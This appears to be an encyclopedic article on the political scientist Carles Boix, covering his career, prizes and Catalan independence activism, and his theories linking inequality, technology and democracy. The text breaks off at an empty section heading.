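# Carles Boix: career, books and views on technological change

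## Who is Carles Boix, and how did his career unfold?

Carles Boix is a political scientist born in Barcelona in 1962. He is the Robert Garrett Professor of Politics and Public Affairs at Princeton University and directs a research group at the University of Barcelona. His four main books cover economic policy in rich democracies, the origins of democracy and dictatorship, the formation of the first states, and the political effects of technological change. Throughout this work, he asks when markets and majority rule can coexist. In August 2025, Oxford University Press published his chapter on this question, "The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism", in the volume *Can Democracy and Capitalism Be Reconciled?*

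In *Carles Boix*, the Barcelona graduate institute IBEI lists Boix's two fields as comparative politics and comparative political economy. Comparative political economy examines how politics and the economy shape each other in different countries. Much of it concerns redistribution, meaning taxes and transfers that move income from richer to poorer people. To gauge how much there is to redistribute, researchers usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all incomes equal) to 1 (one person has everything). To calculate it, they compare each person's income with everyone's, including that person's own, average the gaps, and divide by twice the mean income.

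A small example shows why the coexistence of markets and majority rule is a problem. Take five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The mean is 40, the average gap is 32, and the Gini coefficient is therefore 32/80, or 0.4. Suppose the government taxes every income at 25 percent and returns the proceeds in equal shares of 10. The three poorest people gain, the fourth breaks even, the richest loses 15, and the Gini coefficient drops to 0.3. Three of the five have a reason to vote for this tax, and possibly for a heavier one, which gives the richest person a reason to dislike elections. In much of his work, Boix asks why that conflict stays peaceful in some countries and ends in dictatorship in others.

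### From Barcelona to Princeton

Boix earned a law degree from the University of Barcelona in 1985 and a degree in geography and history there in 1986. He then studied at Harvard, earning a master's in public administration from the Kennedy School of Government in 1990 and a doctorate in political science in 1995. His dissertation won the Toppan Prize, which Harvard gives for the best doctoral thesis in political science. These details come from *Carles Boix i Serra*, published by the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, which is the text of a December 2015 speech to the Catalan academy supporting his candidacy for membership. The speech is a friendly source, but Harms and Sanders (2004), in *Guggenheims go to three on faculty*, give the same years for all four degrees.

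He taught in the political science departments of Ohio State University from 1995 to 1999 and the University of Chicago from 1999 to 2006. While at Ohio State, he held visiting posts at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona in 1996–1997 and spring 1998, and at the Juan March Foundation's social science centre in Madrid in 1997. He made his name with two books published during these years. *Political Parties, Growth and Equality*, on how conservative and social democratic governments manage their economies, came out in Spanish in 1996 and in English in 1998. *Democracy and Redistribution*, on why some countries become and stay democratic, followed in 2003. He has also advised the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank.

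Boix probably moved from Chicago to Princeton in 2006. The Barcelona School of Economics, in *The new Institute for Political Economy and Governance established*, gives his Chicago years as 1999–2006 and has him joining Princeton after that. The speech at the Catalan academy dates his Princeton professorship from 2010, but Princeton University, in *Carles Boix (Politics and Woodrow Wilson School)* (2008), already placed him on its faculty on January 10, 2008, so he arrived no later than that.

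Boix received the Robert Garrett chair afterwards. In April 2010, Princeton's *Nine named fellows of American Academy of Arts and Sciences* (2010) still called him "professor of politics and public affairs", while giving named chairs for five of the other eight people listed. He had the Garrett title by the time he took over a new institute in Barcelona in 2013, so he received the chair between April 2010 and 2013. The 2010 in the Catalan speech may well be the year he received it, though nobody seems to have published the exact date.

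A named chair is a distinction within the rank of full professor. The Daily Princetonian (2026) explains that such chairs usually take their names from large donors, that the university fills them from among its full professors, and that most holders keep them until they leave, retire, die or move to another one. Boix still has his: the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, in its *Faculty Directory*, lists him under the Garrett title. (The school is the same one that older biographies call the Woodrow Wilson School. Princeton dropped Wilson's name in 2020.)

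### The Barcelona posts

Boix has held three positions in Barcelona, at two universities, and their acronyms differ by a letter or two.

Boix became director of the Institute for Political Economy and Governance (IPEG) at Pompeu Fabra University in 2013 and still held the post in December 2015. The university founded the institute with the Barcelona School of Economics and the "la Caixa" Foundation, with support from the Catalan government, and the institute's board chose Boix as director. According to the Barcelona School of Economics, the plan was to use game theory and statistics to study development, welfare and redistribution together with political institutions, and to build a team of about twelve researchers within eight years. Boix wanted the institute to become the leading centre for political economy outside the English-speaking world within ten years.

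He then moved across the city to the University of Barcelona, where he led the new Institutions and Political Economy Research Group (IPERG). The University of Barcelona School of Economics announced the group in *The University of Barcelona hosts an ERC Advanced Grant*. An Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, paid for it. These grants go to senior researchers, and his was worth up to €2.5 million over five years, enough for a core group of around ten people.

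The grant paid for a project Boix had been planning since at least 2004. That year, when he was at Chicago, he told Harms and Sanders that he would spend a year's fellowship studying the rise of party democracy in Western Europe and Australia between 1880 and 1930. He wanted to see how parties mobilized new voters as the right to vote widened, and how electoral rules affected the outcome. Britain, where each district elects one representative, developed a two-party system, while the Netherlands, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes, developed many more parties. He planned to examine records from individual electoral districts and publish a book, *The Birth of Party Democracy*. The European grant supported research under the same title on Europe and North America from 1870 to 1940.

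*Books*, the list on Boix's website, includes no such book, and its latest title is from 2019. He has published the research as articles instead. In 2023 he and Zsuzsanna Magyar published a study of the rise of Swedish social democracy, and an article with J. Lacroix on the divided French right between the world wars was in press in 2026. He, Magyar and Jordi Muñoz have also used Swedish data from 1921 to 1960 to show that changing gender norms raised turnout among women, especially unmarried women.

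The third post is at the Institutions and Political Economy Research Centre (IPERC), also at the University of Barcelona. In *Groups*, IPERC describes itself as a union of three of the university's research groups, including Boix's IPERG. It opened to the public on October 16, 2025, with a round table on the state of democracy. Boix spoke alongside Massimo Morelli of Bocconi University and Susan Stokes of the University of Chicago. Boix and Stokes had edited the *Oxford Handbook of Comparative Politics* together in 2007. Boix (2025) shared the announcements of the event on Bluesky.

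IPERC lists Boix as scientific director and Alfonso Herranz-Loncán as executive director. IPERG, which lists Boix as director, was advertising for a postdoctoral researcher and a research assistant in 2026, so it has outlived its first five-year grant. His Pompeu Fabra directorship appears to be over, since *Carles Boix Home Page* mentions the University of Barcelona group but not IPEG.

### Honors

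Boix's books have won the main prizes in his field. He won the William H. Riker Book Award in 1999 for *Political Parties, Growth and Equality* and in 2004 for *Democracy and Redistribution*. The political economy section of the American Political Science Association gives this award to the best book on political economy published in the previous three calendar years. The Catalan academy was told in 2015 that winning twice was very unusual, and the award's record supports this. *Political Economy Section Award Recipients*, the association's list of winners since 1991, shows that he was the first person on it to win twice and that only Ben Ansell, Gary Cox and Kenneth Shepsle have done so since. *Democracy and Redistribution* also won the 2004 Mattei Dogan Award, which the Society for Comparative Research gives for the best book of comparative research.

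*Choice*, a review publication of the Association of College and Research Libraries, named Boix's book on the origin of states, *Political Order and Inequality* (2015), an Outstanding Academic Title. According to the University of Barcelona School of Economics, the editors pick about 10 percent of the some 7,000 works they review each year, judging scholarship and originality as well as usefulness to undergraduate libraries.

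Boix has twice won the Heinz Eulau Award for the year's best article in the *American Political Science Review*, though biographies usually credit him with only one, dated 1999. The American Political Science Association's *Heinz I. Eulau Award Previous Recipients* lists the first under 2000, for "Setting the Rules of the Game", on how advanced democracies chose their electoral systems. The dates probably differ because the jury honors articles from the year before.

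The second came in 2015, for "Bones of Contention", which Boix wrote with the Yale political scientist Frances Rosenbluth. They used archaeological and ethnographic evidence on human height to measure inequality in societies that left no income records. Where a few people control the food, the well fed grow taller than the rest, and heights vary more. In comments published by Political Science Now in *Heinz I. Eulau Award Winners Announced!*, the jury praised the use of untapped data and the range of cases, which include ancient Egypt, the Zuni of North America and France before the Revolution. It also noted that the scope and availability of the data limited the findings. Another article, "Democracy, Development, and the International System", won an award from another section of the American Political Science Association in 2012.

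Boix has also received honors that recognize him rather than a single work. In 2004 he won a Guggenheim fellowship, which funds a project and is awarded for past achievement and "exceptional promise for future accomplishment". The foundation chose 185 artists, scholars and scientists from more than 3,200 applicants in that round. In 2010 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society and policy research centre, elected him as one of 229 new fellows. In *Carles Boix*, the academy describes him as among the first to bring questions of globalization into comparative politics.

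Boix is a corresponding member of the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, the Catalan academy, in its philosophy and social sciences section. The main reason given for admitting him, in the speech of December 2015, was his scholarship. The second was that he defended Catalonia's interests effectively abroad.

### His public role in Catalonia

Boix has lived in the United States for most of his adult life but has taken part in Catalan politics throughout, supporting independence from Spain. From 2013 to 2017 he sat on the Advisory Council for the National Transition, which the Catalan government set up to advise it on an independence vote and the institutions a new state would need. He was a founding member of the Wilson collective, a group of Catalan academics, several at foreign universities, who argued that Catalans had a right to decide on independence. In September 2015 he signed a scientists'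 manifesto for Junts pel Sí, the pro-independence alliance in that month's regional election. He has written columns for the Catalan-language newspaper *Ara*. His writing for Catalan readers has won prizes, including a 2002 essay prize for *L'obertura catalana* and a journalism prize in 2012.

Boix makes an economic case that a Catalan state would be viable. In *El catalanisme en la conjuntura contemporània* (2013), he argues that European integration favors more autonomy for Catalonia for economic reasons but strengthens the central state for institutional ones. He expects the outcome to depend on whether Catalan trade with Europe keeps growing at the expense of trade with the rest of Spain. When countries protect themselves with tariffs, firms in a small state have only a small home market to sell to, so belonging to a large state is valuable. The European Union has no tariffs between members,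 so a firm in Barcelona can sell in Munich as easily as in Madrid. Boix concludes that very small nations therefore become viable as states again.

Opponents of independence disputed that Catalonia would keep this access. The European Commission had held since 2004 that when part of a member state becomes independent, the Union's treaties stop applying there. Under that interpretation, a Catalan state would start outside the Union and have to apply for admission, which requires the consent of every member, including Spain. The Spanish government emphasized this point and also held that the 1978 constitution, which declares the nation indivisible, ruled out secession regardless of the economic case. Supporters of independence replied that new trade barriers would also hurt Spain and the rest of Europe, which would therefore find a way to avoid them. The dispute is mostly about the transition.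 Luxembourg and Malta show that a small state can do well once it is inside the Union, but Boix's argument also requires that a region could leave Spain and keep its place in the European market, which their example does not settle.

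## What did he argue about parties, inequality and the origins of democracy?

In his first book, *Political Parties, Growth and Equality* (1998), Boix argued that left and right could still pursue different policies in open markets, though he accepted part of the case against this view. Many scholars in the 1990s thought that open markets left elected governments very little to decide. Capital could leave a country that taxed it heavily, and a government that tried to spend its way out of a recession risked inflation and a falling currency. These scholars therefore expected left and right to end up with much the same policies.

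### Parties in an open economy

Boix accepted that open markets make demand management harder, meaning the use of public spending and interest rates to keep people in work when the economy slows. But governments can also work on the supply side, by changing how much capital a country has and how skilled its workers are, and he argued that parties still differed sharply there because of a trade-off between jobs and equality. Cutting taxes and social protection encourages investment and hiring but widens the gap between rich and poor. Generous transfers narrow the gap but can slow growth.

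In the chapter *Supply-Side Economic Strategies from a Comparative Perspective (I)*, Boix set out how each side handles the trade-off. Social democrats raise taxes on the well-off and spend the money on infrastructure, education and training. If low-paid workers become more productive, they can earn more without becoming too expensive to employ. Conservatives cut taxes, sell state-owned firms and leave investment to private owners. Working-class voters tend to support the first strategy and middle-class voters the second.

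In *Political parties and the supply side of the economy* (1997), Boix tested this on public investment and education spending in the rich countries of the OECD between 1960 and 1990. He found that left-wing governments spent more on both throughout the period, and that a country's openness to trade did not constrain the choice. The way each country organized its economy also affected policy, but only until the oil shock of the 1970s. Parties therefore mattered more on their own after the shock, when globalization was supposed to be making them irrelevant. In *Partisan Governments, the International Economy, and Macroeconomic Policies in Advanced Nations, 1960-93* (2000), he found that parties also affected monetary and fiscal policy, but that the size of the effect changed over time.

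Spain was his main example of the social democratic strategy. The Socialist party (PSOE) under Felipe González won the 1982 election promising economic expansion but dropped the idea almost at once, partly because France's Socialist government had just tried it and failed. The González government brought inflation down from 14.4 percent in 1982 to 4.8 percent in 1988 and raised taxes. In *Building a Socialdemocratic Strategy in Southern Europe* (1995), Boix reports that government revenue rose from 32.4 percent of GDP in 1982 to 40.1 percent in 1991. Spending on public works, education and job programs rose from 6.3 to 10.4 percent, which equaled just over half of the new revenue. Social spending barely changed until 1989, then rose by almost two points in two years as public pressure for higher transfers became too strong to resist.

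That pressure was one of two limits Boix found. The other was Spain's system of wage bargaining, which made it expensive to bring inflation down. The strategy also lost the party centrist and white-collar voters in the cities, though it kept blue-collar workers and gained support among the unemployed, the retired and people in poorer regions. Boix writes in *The Political and Electoral Dimensions of the PSOE's Economic Strategy* that González found it increasingly difficult to satisfy both moderates who disliked taxes and radicals who wanted more spending.

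Britain's Conservatives, in power from 1979, were just as strict about inflation, which fell from an average of 16 percent in 1974–79 to under 4 percent in the early 1990s. Their supply-side policies were the opposite of the Spanish Socialists'. According to *The Political and Electoral Dimensions of the Conservative Economic Strategy*, the Conservatives cut tax rates, deregulated the labor market and dismantled the public business sector, partly to build a lasting coalition of voters.

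Wagemans (2000), reviewing the book in *Acta Politica*, found the two cases convincing and called the whole work "an absolute masterpiece". The cases fit the argument well, but Spain and Britain differed in more than the party in power. In 1984, sixteen of Spain's seventeen regions had incomes below 75 percent of the European Community average, and the country joined the Community in 1986. A conservative government in Madrid might have built many of the same roads. The statistical comparison is better evidence on this point because it covers many countries over thirty years, but it ends in 1990, before the euro and its limits on deficits. In the conclusion to *Political Parties, Growth and Equality* (1998), Boix granted that domestic institutions and the world economy are still needed to explain why rich countries differ.

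In *Setting the Rules of the Game* (1999), Boix applied the same view of parties to electoral systems. When countries extended the vote to all men or all adults, mostly by the end of the First World War, some kept single-member districts and others adopted proportional representation. Boix argued that ruling parties chose whichever rule would save them the most seats. In Sweden and Denmark the Socialists were strong and the older parties evenly matched, so anti-socialist voters could not tell which of them to rally behind, and proportional representation prevented a Socialist landslide. In Britain such voters could rally behind the Conservatives, and in the United States the socialists were too weak to matter, so both countries kept the old rule. Across 22 interwar democracies, the size of this socialist threat and the size of the country explained 61 percent of the variation in the vote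 share a party needed to win seats. Kreuzer (2010), in *Historical Knowledge and Quantitative Analysis*, objected that political scientists, Boix among them, often do not read historians carefully, which weakens their data and statistical results. Boix replied in *Electoral Markets, Party Strategies, and Proportional Representation* (2010) by re-examining what each party stood to gain and how those interests turned into laws. Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2010), in *Coevolution of Capitalism and Political Representation*, argued that a right-wing party trying to contain the left would never choose proportional representation, because it tends to produce centre-left coalitions that redistribute more. This is a serious problem for Boix's account, although a party facing an outright Socialist majority might still prefer a coalition it had some chance of joining.

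### When do the rich accept elections?

The 1999 article took universal suffrage as given. Boix noted in a footnote that ruling parties could also have refused it, if they thought they could keep power by force without losing too much. *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) is about that earlier decision on whether to grant suffrage. He had presented a formal model of the decision in Madrid in December 1999 and published the model as *Democracy and Inequality* (2001).

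The model starts from the conflict in the earlier five-person example, where a poorer majority can vote to tax the rich and share out the proceeds. Under a dictatorship, the rich avoid this tax, but they have to spend money on repression and risk losing a violent conflict. They accept elections when they expect to lose less from redistribution than from repression.

If the government shares out the tax revenue equally, a rich person's net loss is the tax rate times the difference between their income and the mean. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, where mean income is 100 and repression would cost each rich person 45.

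| Situation | Income of each rich person | Tax rate | Tax paid | Share received | Net loss | The rich prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest fifth hold 60% of income | 300 | 30% | 90 | 30 | 60 | Dictatorship |
| Richest fifth hold 40% of income | 200 | 30% | 60 | 30 | 30 | Democracy |
| Richest fifth hold 60%, but can move their assets | 300 | 10% | 30 | 10 | 20 | Democracy |

The first two rows show the effect of inequality. They probably understate it, because the tax rate is the same in both, while Boix expects a majority in a more unequal country to vote for a higher rate.

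The third row shows the effect of asset specificity, which is how far wealth loses value when its owner moves it elsewhere. A landowner cannot take a farm abroad, so a majority can tax it heavily. An engineer can take know-how almost anywhere, so voters who expect such people to leave will settle for a lower tax. Democracy can then survive a good deal of inequality. The same reasoning helps explain why some oil states are both rich and authoritarian, because whoever controls the government also controls the oil, which cannot be moved abroad to escape that control.

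Repression costs the rich more when the excluded are stronger. If the poor organize and the cost to each rich person rises from 45 to 70, the rich would do better to accept elections and lose 60 each, even in the first row.

The least straightforward part of Boix's argument is the effect of income level. He reasons that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have many, so the rich in a wealthy country mind taxes less. But a tax is a percentage of income. The tax in the first row takes a fifth of a rich person's income, and in a country ten times as wealthy it would still take a fifth, or 600 out of 3,000. If the value of an extra dollar falls exactly in proportion to income, a common assumption in economics, the rich would mind the two losses equally. For growth to make democracy safer, the value of an extra dollar has to fall faster than that, or repression has to become more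 costly relative to income. Whether growth protects democracy is therefore largely an empirical question.

### The record of democratic breakdowns

Boix, Michael Miller and Sebastian Rosato published a dataset in 2013 that classifies countries as democracies or dictatorships in every year from 1800 to 2007. It counts a country as a democracy if elections are free and fair and at least half of adult men can vote. Boix summarizes the results in the 2021 chapter *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*. The data contain 69 democratic breakdowns, including Germany in 1933 and Chile in 1973. Half took place in countries with an income per head below $2,500, a third between $2,500 and $5,000, and the remaining dozen or so between $5,000 and $10,000. None took place above $10,000.

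These are counts, and the risk also depends on how many democracies there were at each income level. In an earlier study, published in 1996, Adam Przeworski and three colleagues used data for 1950 to 1990 to estimate that a democracy with an income per head between $1,000 and $2,000 could expect to last about 16 years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of breakdown of about 6 percent. They found no breakdowns above roughly $6,000, so the estimated risk there was close to zero.

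A risk close to zero can still produce breakdowns, though. Suppose rich democracies have gone 1,000 country-years without one (again a round number for illustration). By the usual statistical standard, each country's yearly risk could still be up to 0.3 percent. With 33 rich democracies in the world, that would mean about one breakdown every ten years.

### Objections to the theory

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson agree with Boix that democracy is a struggle over redistribution, but they disagree with him about very equal societies. They argue that elites extend the vote because they fear a revolution, and because nobody would believe a mere promise to share wealth once the danger had passed. Where incomes are fairly equal, the poor have little reason to revolt, so the elite is under no pressure to give up power. They therefore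 expect democratization to be most likely at middling levels of inequality, whereas Boix argues that more equality always makes it more likely. The two theories largely agree about whether democracy survives once established, since in both of them inequality gives the rich a reason to back a coup.

Both theories also assume that democracies redistribute. Acemoglu and Robinson later tested this with two co-authors in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* and found that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of GDP but has no robust effect on inequality. The rise in taxes is consistent with Boix's model, in which the rich fear being taxed. But if much of the money never reaches the poor, it is harder to explain why poor majorities would want democracy for the sake of redistribution.

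Ben Ansell and David Samuels reject the premise that the rich mainly fear the poor. In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), they argue that rising income inequality often means that a new class of merchants and industrialists is getting rich without having any political power. These people fear a ruler who can seize their property, and they want a parliament to protect them. To add this to the illustration above, suppose an autocrat also taxes the 300 at 30 percent but gives nothing back. In this most unequal case, the rich now lose 90 under dictatorship and 60 under democracy, so they favor democracy. Ansell and Samuels therefore expect income inequality to promote democratization and land inequality to hinder it. Boix's argument about asset specificity also implies that landowners resist democracy, so the two sides mostly disagree about unequal societies where the wealth is in trade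 and industry.

In a 2012 article, Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined the changes of regime between 1980 and 2000 case by case. They found conflict over distribution in just over half of the transitions to democracy and in less than a third of the transitions away from it. Boix's model allows for peaceful transitions, because the rich give way without a fight when they have little to lose. However, a substantial number of the transitions took place in highly unequal countries, where he would expect the rich to resist. The low figure for breakdowns is probably a bigger problem for him, because his central explanation of why democracies fall is a rich minority escaping redistribution.

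Boix later added to the theory in his 2011 article "Democracy, Development, and the International System", arguing that the effect of economic development on democracy depends on what the great powers want. After 1815 conservative monarchies helped each other put down liberal revolts, and during the Cold War both superpowers supported friendly dictators. When a patron withdraws, as the Soviet Union did in 1989, repression suddenly becomes much harder for the local rulers, and a dictatorship can collapse without any change in inequality. This accounts for some of Haggard and Kaufman's cases, but it means that domestic inequality explains less than the 2003 book suggested.

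A second addition to the model concerns income. Pablo Beramendi, Boix and Daniel Stegmueller studied every sovereign country since 1900 and found that inequality endangers democracy in poorer countries but not in highly developed ones. Their explanation is that very wealthy people hardly notice higher taxes, and the model depends on the value of an extra dollar falling steeply in this way as people get richer. The finding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since rich countries also have stronger courts and larger middle classes, which could protect democracy too.

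### Are rich democracies safe?

Income per head in the United States is several times $10,000, so a democratic breakdown there would be far outside the pattern. Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt argue in *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (2025) that one has already happened. They say Donald Trump's second term has turned the country into a competitive authoritarian system, where parties still compete in elections but those in power routinely abuse their position.

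Whether this counts as a breakdown in Boix's sense depends on where one sets the threshold for democracy. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* distinguishes backsliding, the gradual erosion of democratic institutions, from a change to a regime that no longer meets minimum democratic standards. Boix's definition of democracy requires that nobody knows before an election who will win. A country whose incumbent tilts the contest but can still lose it is a borderline case, and a dataset with only two categories has to classify it as either a democracy or a non-democracy.

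Przeworski, who did more than anyone to establish that rich democracies survive, wrote in *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary* (2025) that he could find neither a category nor a historical precedent for the American case. His statistical model, which uses a country's income and its past changes of governing party, put the chance of democracy dying in the United States at one in 1.8 million per year. By August 2026 he had conceded that he was wrong about the country, according to Francesc Trillas's Real Progress blog post *Democracy Is in Danger, and Not Only in the United States* (2026). Przeworski calls the American case a "black swan" but maintains that democracy is surviving in many other places. He told ECPS, in *Professor Przeworski*, that he does not believe there is a worldwide crisis of democracy.

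Hungary may be a second exception to the general pattern, which would more or less survive just one. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, concluded in 2020 that Hungary was no longer a democracy, and its income is also well above the $10,000 line. *Democracy’s Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, goes further and argues that older, more historical theories would have pointed to the danger in Western countries, especially the United States.

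In 2021 Boix considered whether high income only appeared to protect democracy because rich countries in the twentieth century were also fairly equal. If so, rising inequality could bring down a rich democracy. He thought this debatable, citing his work with Beramendi and Stegmueller and the near disappearance of extreme poverty, once a main source of riots, revolutions and coups. In 1850 about half of western Europeans were as poor as people in the poorest African countries are today. Now more than 90 percent of people in Europe and North America have incomes that only the top 5 percent there reached in the early nineteenth century.

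These are good reasons to expect fewer coups and revolutions in rich countries, and the breakdown figures support them. They are less relevant to the United States and Hungary, where elected leaders weakened the limits on their own power with the support of millions of ordinary voters. In Boix's model, people compare democracy with dictatorship and choose the one that leaves them better off. Voters may never face that choice directly when institutions erode gradually, because no single step is large enough to fight over.

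## How did he come to write about technological change?

The model in *Democracy and Redistribution* takes inequality as given and works out its political consequences, without explaining why some societies are so much more unequal than others. In *Political Order and Inequality* (2015), Boix traced the difference to technology. New ways of producing food made some people richer than their neighbors, and the weapons of the time largely determined which of them ended up in charge.

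### Producers, looters and the first states

For most of history people lived together without a state. Boix agrees with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes that people are mostly selfish, but he doesn't think they need a ruler to keep them from permanent war. In the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of about 1,100 societies, more than four-fifths of simple foraging communities have no political chief. Their members help those who help them back. They watch each other constantly, gossip about anyone who shirks, and punish offenders with sarcasm, blows, expulsion or death.

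This works only while people are roughly equal, both in what they produce and in how well they fight. In an example with invented numbers, two neighbors each harvest 10 a year. A raider captures half the victim's harvest but loses 6 through missed work and likely retaliation. Neither neighbor raids, because he would gain 5 and lose 6. Then one neighbor learns to farm a fertile river bank and harvests 30. Raiding that farm brings in 15, for a net gain of 9, and the peace breaks down.

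Boix calls the people who gain from the new technique producers and those who miss out looters. He describes two ways of restoring order. In the first, the looter stops raiding in return for a regular payment, and so becomes a monarch who collects a tax. The economist Mancur Olson had earlier called such rulers "stationary bandits". In the example, a payment of 9 a year would leave the looter as well off as raiding would, and the producer would lose 9 instead of 15. In the second, producers build walls and arm themselves until a raid would cost the looter more than the 15 it brings in, and they govern themselves as a republic. This is worth doing if defense costs them less than 9 a year.

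Boix argues that subjects in the first of these arrangements obey the monarch because the monarch can hurt them, although they are better off than in a war of all against all. He disagrees with economists who describe the arrangement as a contract in which subjects buy protection.

Military technology matters because it changes the cost of raiding. If horses cut the raider's cost from 6 to 2, the producer has to pay 13 to be left alone. In the first half of the second millennium BC, horses and light chariots let poor herders from the steppe ravage the Middle East, India and China. The iron stirrup later helped a mounted aristocracy dominate early medieval Europe. In the mountains of southern Greece, cavalry was of little use and iron weapons were cheap, so free citizens fought on foot and in many places governed themselves. Even so, republics stayed small and rare, because productive people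 give up a lot of output when they serve as soldiers, and a hired army may turn on its employers.

The Ethnographic Atlas also provides Boix's main statistical evidence. The probability that a society has a chiefdom rises from close to 0 among hunter-gatherers to 20 percent among fishing communities and 85 percent among full farmers. The probability of a state is under 5 percent among fishing societies and 54 percent among farming ones.

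These figures fit the theory, but they would look much the same if chiefs and states had come first and pushed people into farming. *Working or Looting?* (Silve 2017) discusses how Boix deals with this. Boix measures a region's natural economic potential, which its rulers did not create, and finds that formal institutions are more common where the potential is higher. This helps, although people may have moved to the regions that suited them best.

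The other case is northwestern Alaska, where Eskimo communities invented the drag float 1,200 to 1,400 years ago. It made whaling safer and allowed larger settlements. Around the year 1200 the climate changed and left fewer good places to hunt whales. Conflict over those places followed, and the communities there developed formal authority and three social ranks. The communities did not cause the change in climate, so this is stronger evidence that concentrated wealth came before hierarchy, though it is a single case.

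Where professional warriors took control, inequality grew further. Royal elites in Mycenae and ancient Egypt were seven to nine centimeters taller than commoners.

Boix also blames politics for the poverty of the preindustrial world. Monarchs obstructed any new class that might threaten them, and republics were too small and short-lived for their growth to spread. On the eve of the Industrial Revolution, 95 percent of people still lived on less than $2 a day, in 1990 dollars. In his account, northwestern Europe escaped because its towns were rich enough to buy firearms and defend themselves. Its landowners then found they could earn more by investing in industry than by living off the land.

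Reviewers liked the book but were less convinced by its account of the modern economy. Silve thought the formal model did not help explain the industrial breakthrough. Alesina (2016), in *Review of Political Order and Inequality*, sympathized with the basic idea but wanted more detailed evidence on the Industrial Revolution and recent history. Wade (2015), in an otherwise very positive review, found the division into producers and looters inadequate for Western capitalism in recent decades. Nye (2016), in *Political Order and Inequality*, instead criticized Boix for saying little about how armies and bureaucracies organize themselves internally, a factor that might explain why so few societies are good at both production and war.

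Wade's point is the most relevant to what Boix did next. A factory owner and a factory worker are both producers, so a theory about plunder can't explain much of the gap between them.

### When did he turn to modern technology?

Boix had begun to fill this gap in the closing pages of the 2015 book, whose proofs date from 2014. There he attributes modern inequality partly to the kind of worker each technology requires. Early factories replaced artisans with unskilled workers, the inventions of the late nineteenth century favored skilled ones, and automation has recently increased inequality again. In a footnote, he considers a world where intelligent machines do all the work and capital is the only factor of production.

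He also asked whether democracies correct such shocks. He saw the northern United States as evidence that they do in the long run. Industrialization had made incomes more unequal there, but schooling then expanded and wages evened out.

According to the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, Boix had finished another manuscript, titled "Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroad", by December 2015. *Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads* (Boix, 2019), the published book, came out on May 28, 2019.

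In a 2020 talk, *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, Boix gave two reasons for writing the book. He wanted to return to the old question of whether democracy and capitalism are compatible, and to understand why people in rich countries had come to distrust politicians and to abstain or vote for populist parties.

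Boix did not present the new book as a sequel to the 2015 one, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly safe one given how the earlier book ends. The Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election, both in 2016, came too late to have started the project. They may well have influenced the final text, since the book came out more than three years after the manuscript.

### Three kinds of capitalism

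Boix (2022), in *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, argues that people who disagreed about whether democracy and capitalism are compatible may all be at least partly right, because they were describing different capitalisms. In the nineteenth century, Karl Marx and the historian Thomas Macaulay, who agreed on little else, both thought that universal suffrage and private property could not coexist. A hundred years later, the sociologist Daniel Bell saw a broad consensus in favor of both, and today many people are worried again.

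In Boix's explanation, a new technology replaces some workers and makes others (its complementary labor) more productive. Demand for complementary labor, together with the number of people who can do the work, affects wages and inequality. Inequality in turn affects politics through the conflict over redistribution that he had modeled earlier.

| Link in the chain | Manchester model (19th century) | Detroit model (most of the 20th century) | Silicon Valley model (since the 1970s) |
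|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Mechanized factories | Electricity and the assembly line | Computers and the internet |
| Complementary labor | Unskilled | Semi-skilled | Highly educated |
| Wages and inequality | Low wages, high inequality | Rising wages, falling inequality | Slow or no growth in median earnings, rising inequality |
| Politics | Restricted right to vote | Universal suffrage and moderate parties | Distrust, abstention and polarization |

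As the Manchester column shows, demand for unskilled workers did little to raise their pay, because almost anyone could do the work and employers had little reason to offer more. Real wages started to rise quickly only after about 1860, when capital had grown enough to employ all the available workers.

In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) gives figures for each stage. The share of skilled workers in American manufacturing fell from 39 percent in 1850 to 23 percent in 1910. British workers received about 60 percent of national income in 1800 and 45 percent by 1845, and British men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760. Faced with this much discontent, elites gave the vote only to well-off townspeople. As late as 1914, only about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections and universal male suffrage.

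One of his British figures fits less well. The richest fifth's share of income peaked at 63 percent in 1801, when most manufacturing still took place outside factories, and had fallen to 58 percent by 1867.

In the Detroit model, factories needed workers who could read instructions and install and repair machines. The proportion of common laborers in American iron and steel fell by half between 1910 and 1931. Large corporations also hired more office staff, and white-collar employees rose from 15 percent of the manufacturing workforce in 1920 to 30 percent in 1970. Average earnings in American industry and commerce more than tripled between 1937 and 1975, in line with productivity. In England and Wales, the richest tenth's share of income fell from just under 50 percent in 1914 to less than 30 percent in the late 1960s.

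Boix thinks the main cause of this equalization was the demand for more skilled labor, while other scholars credit the world wars or trade unions. As workers prospered, extremist parties lost their appeal, and the rich had less to fear from elections.

This account is weakest on the period between the wars. Only 13 of the 28 democracies that existed after the First World War were left in 1940, but after 1945 democracy took hold across much of Western Europe. Boix observes that the industrial structure of most European countries in the late 1940s was not very different from that of the 1920s. He attributes democracy's postwar success partly to a pact between capital and labor, in which workers moderated their demands in exchange for growth. If that is right, democracy in Western Europe depended on a political bargain as well as the new technology.

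In the Silicon Valley model, computers take over tasks that follow a fixed procedure, in offices as well as in factories. Routine occupations employed almost 45 percent of working-age Americans until the mid-1980s and 31 percent in 2014. Managerial and professional jobs grew from 28 percent of civilian employment in 1980 to 39 percent in 2010. American labor productivity doubled between 1975 and 2016. Median earnings stayed flat, while the earnings of people with postgraduate degrees doubled.

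Cheaper communication and transport also made it easier to move production abroad. Boix cites estimates that trade and relocation account for about a third of the jobs lost in recent decades, so he does not attribute all the damage directly to machines.

### Why did the established parties react so late?

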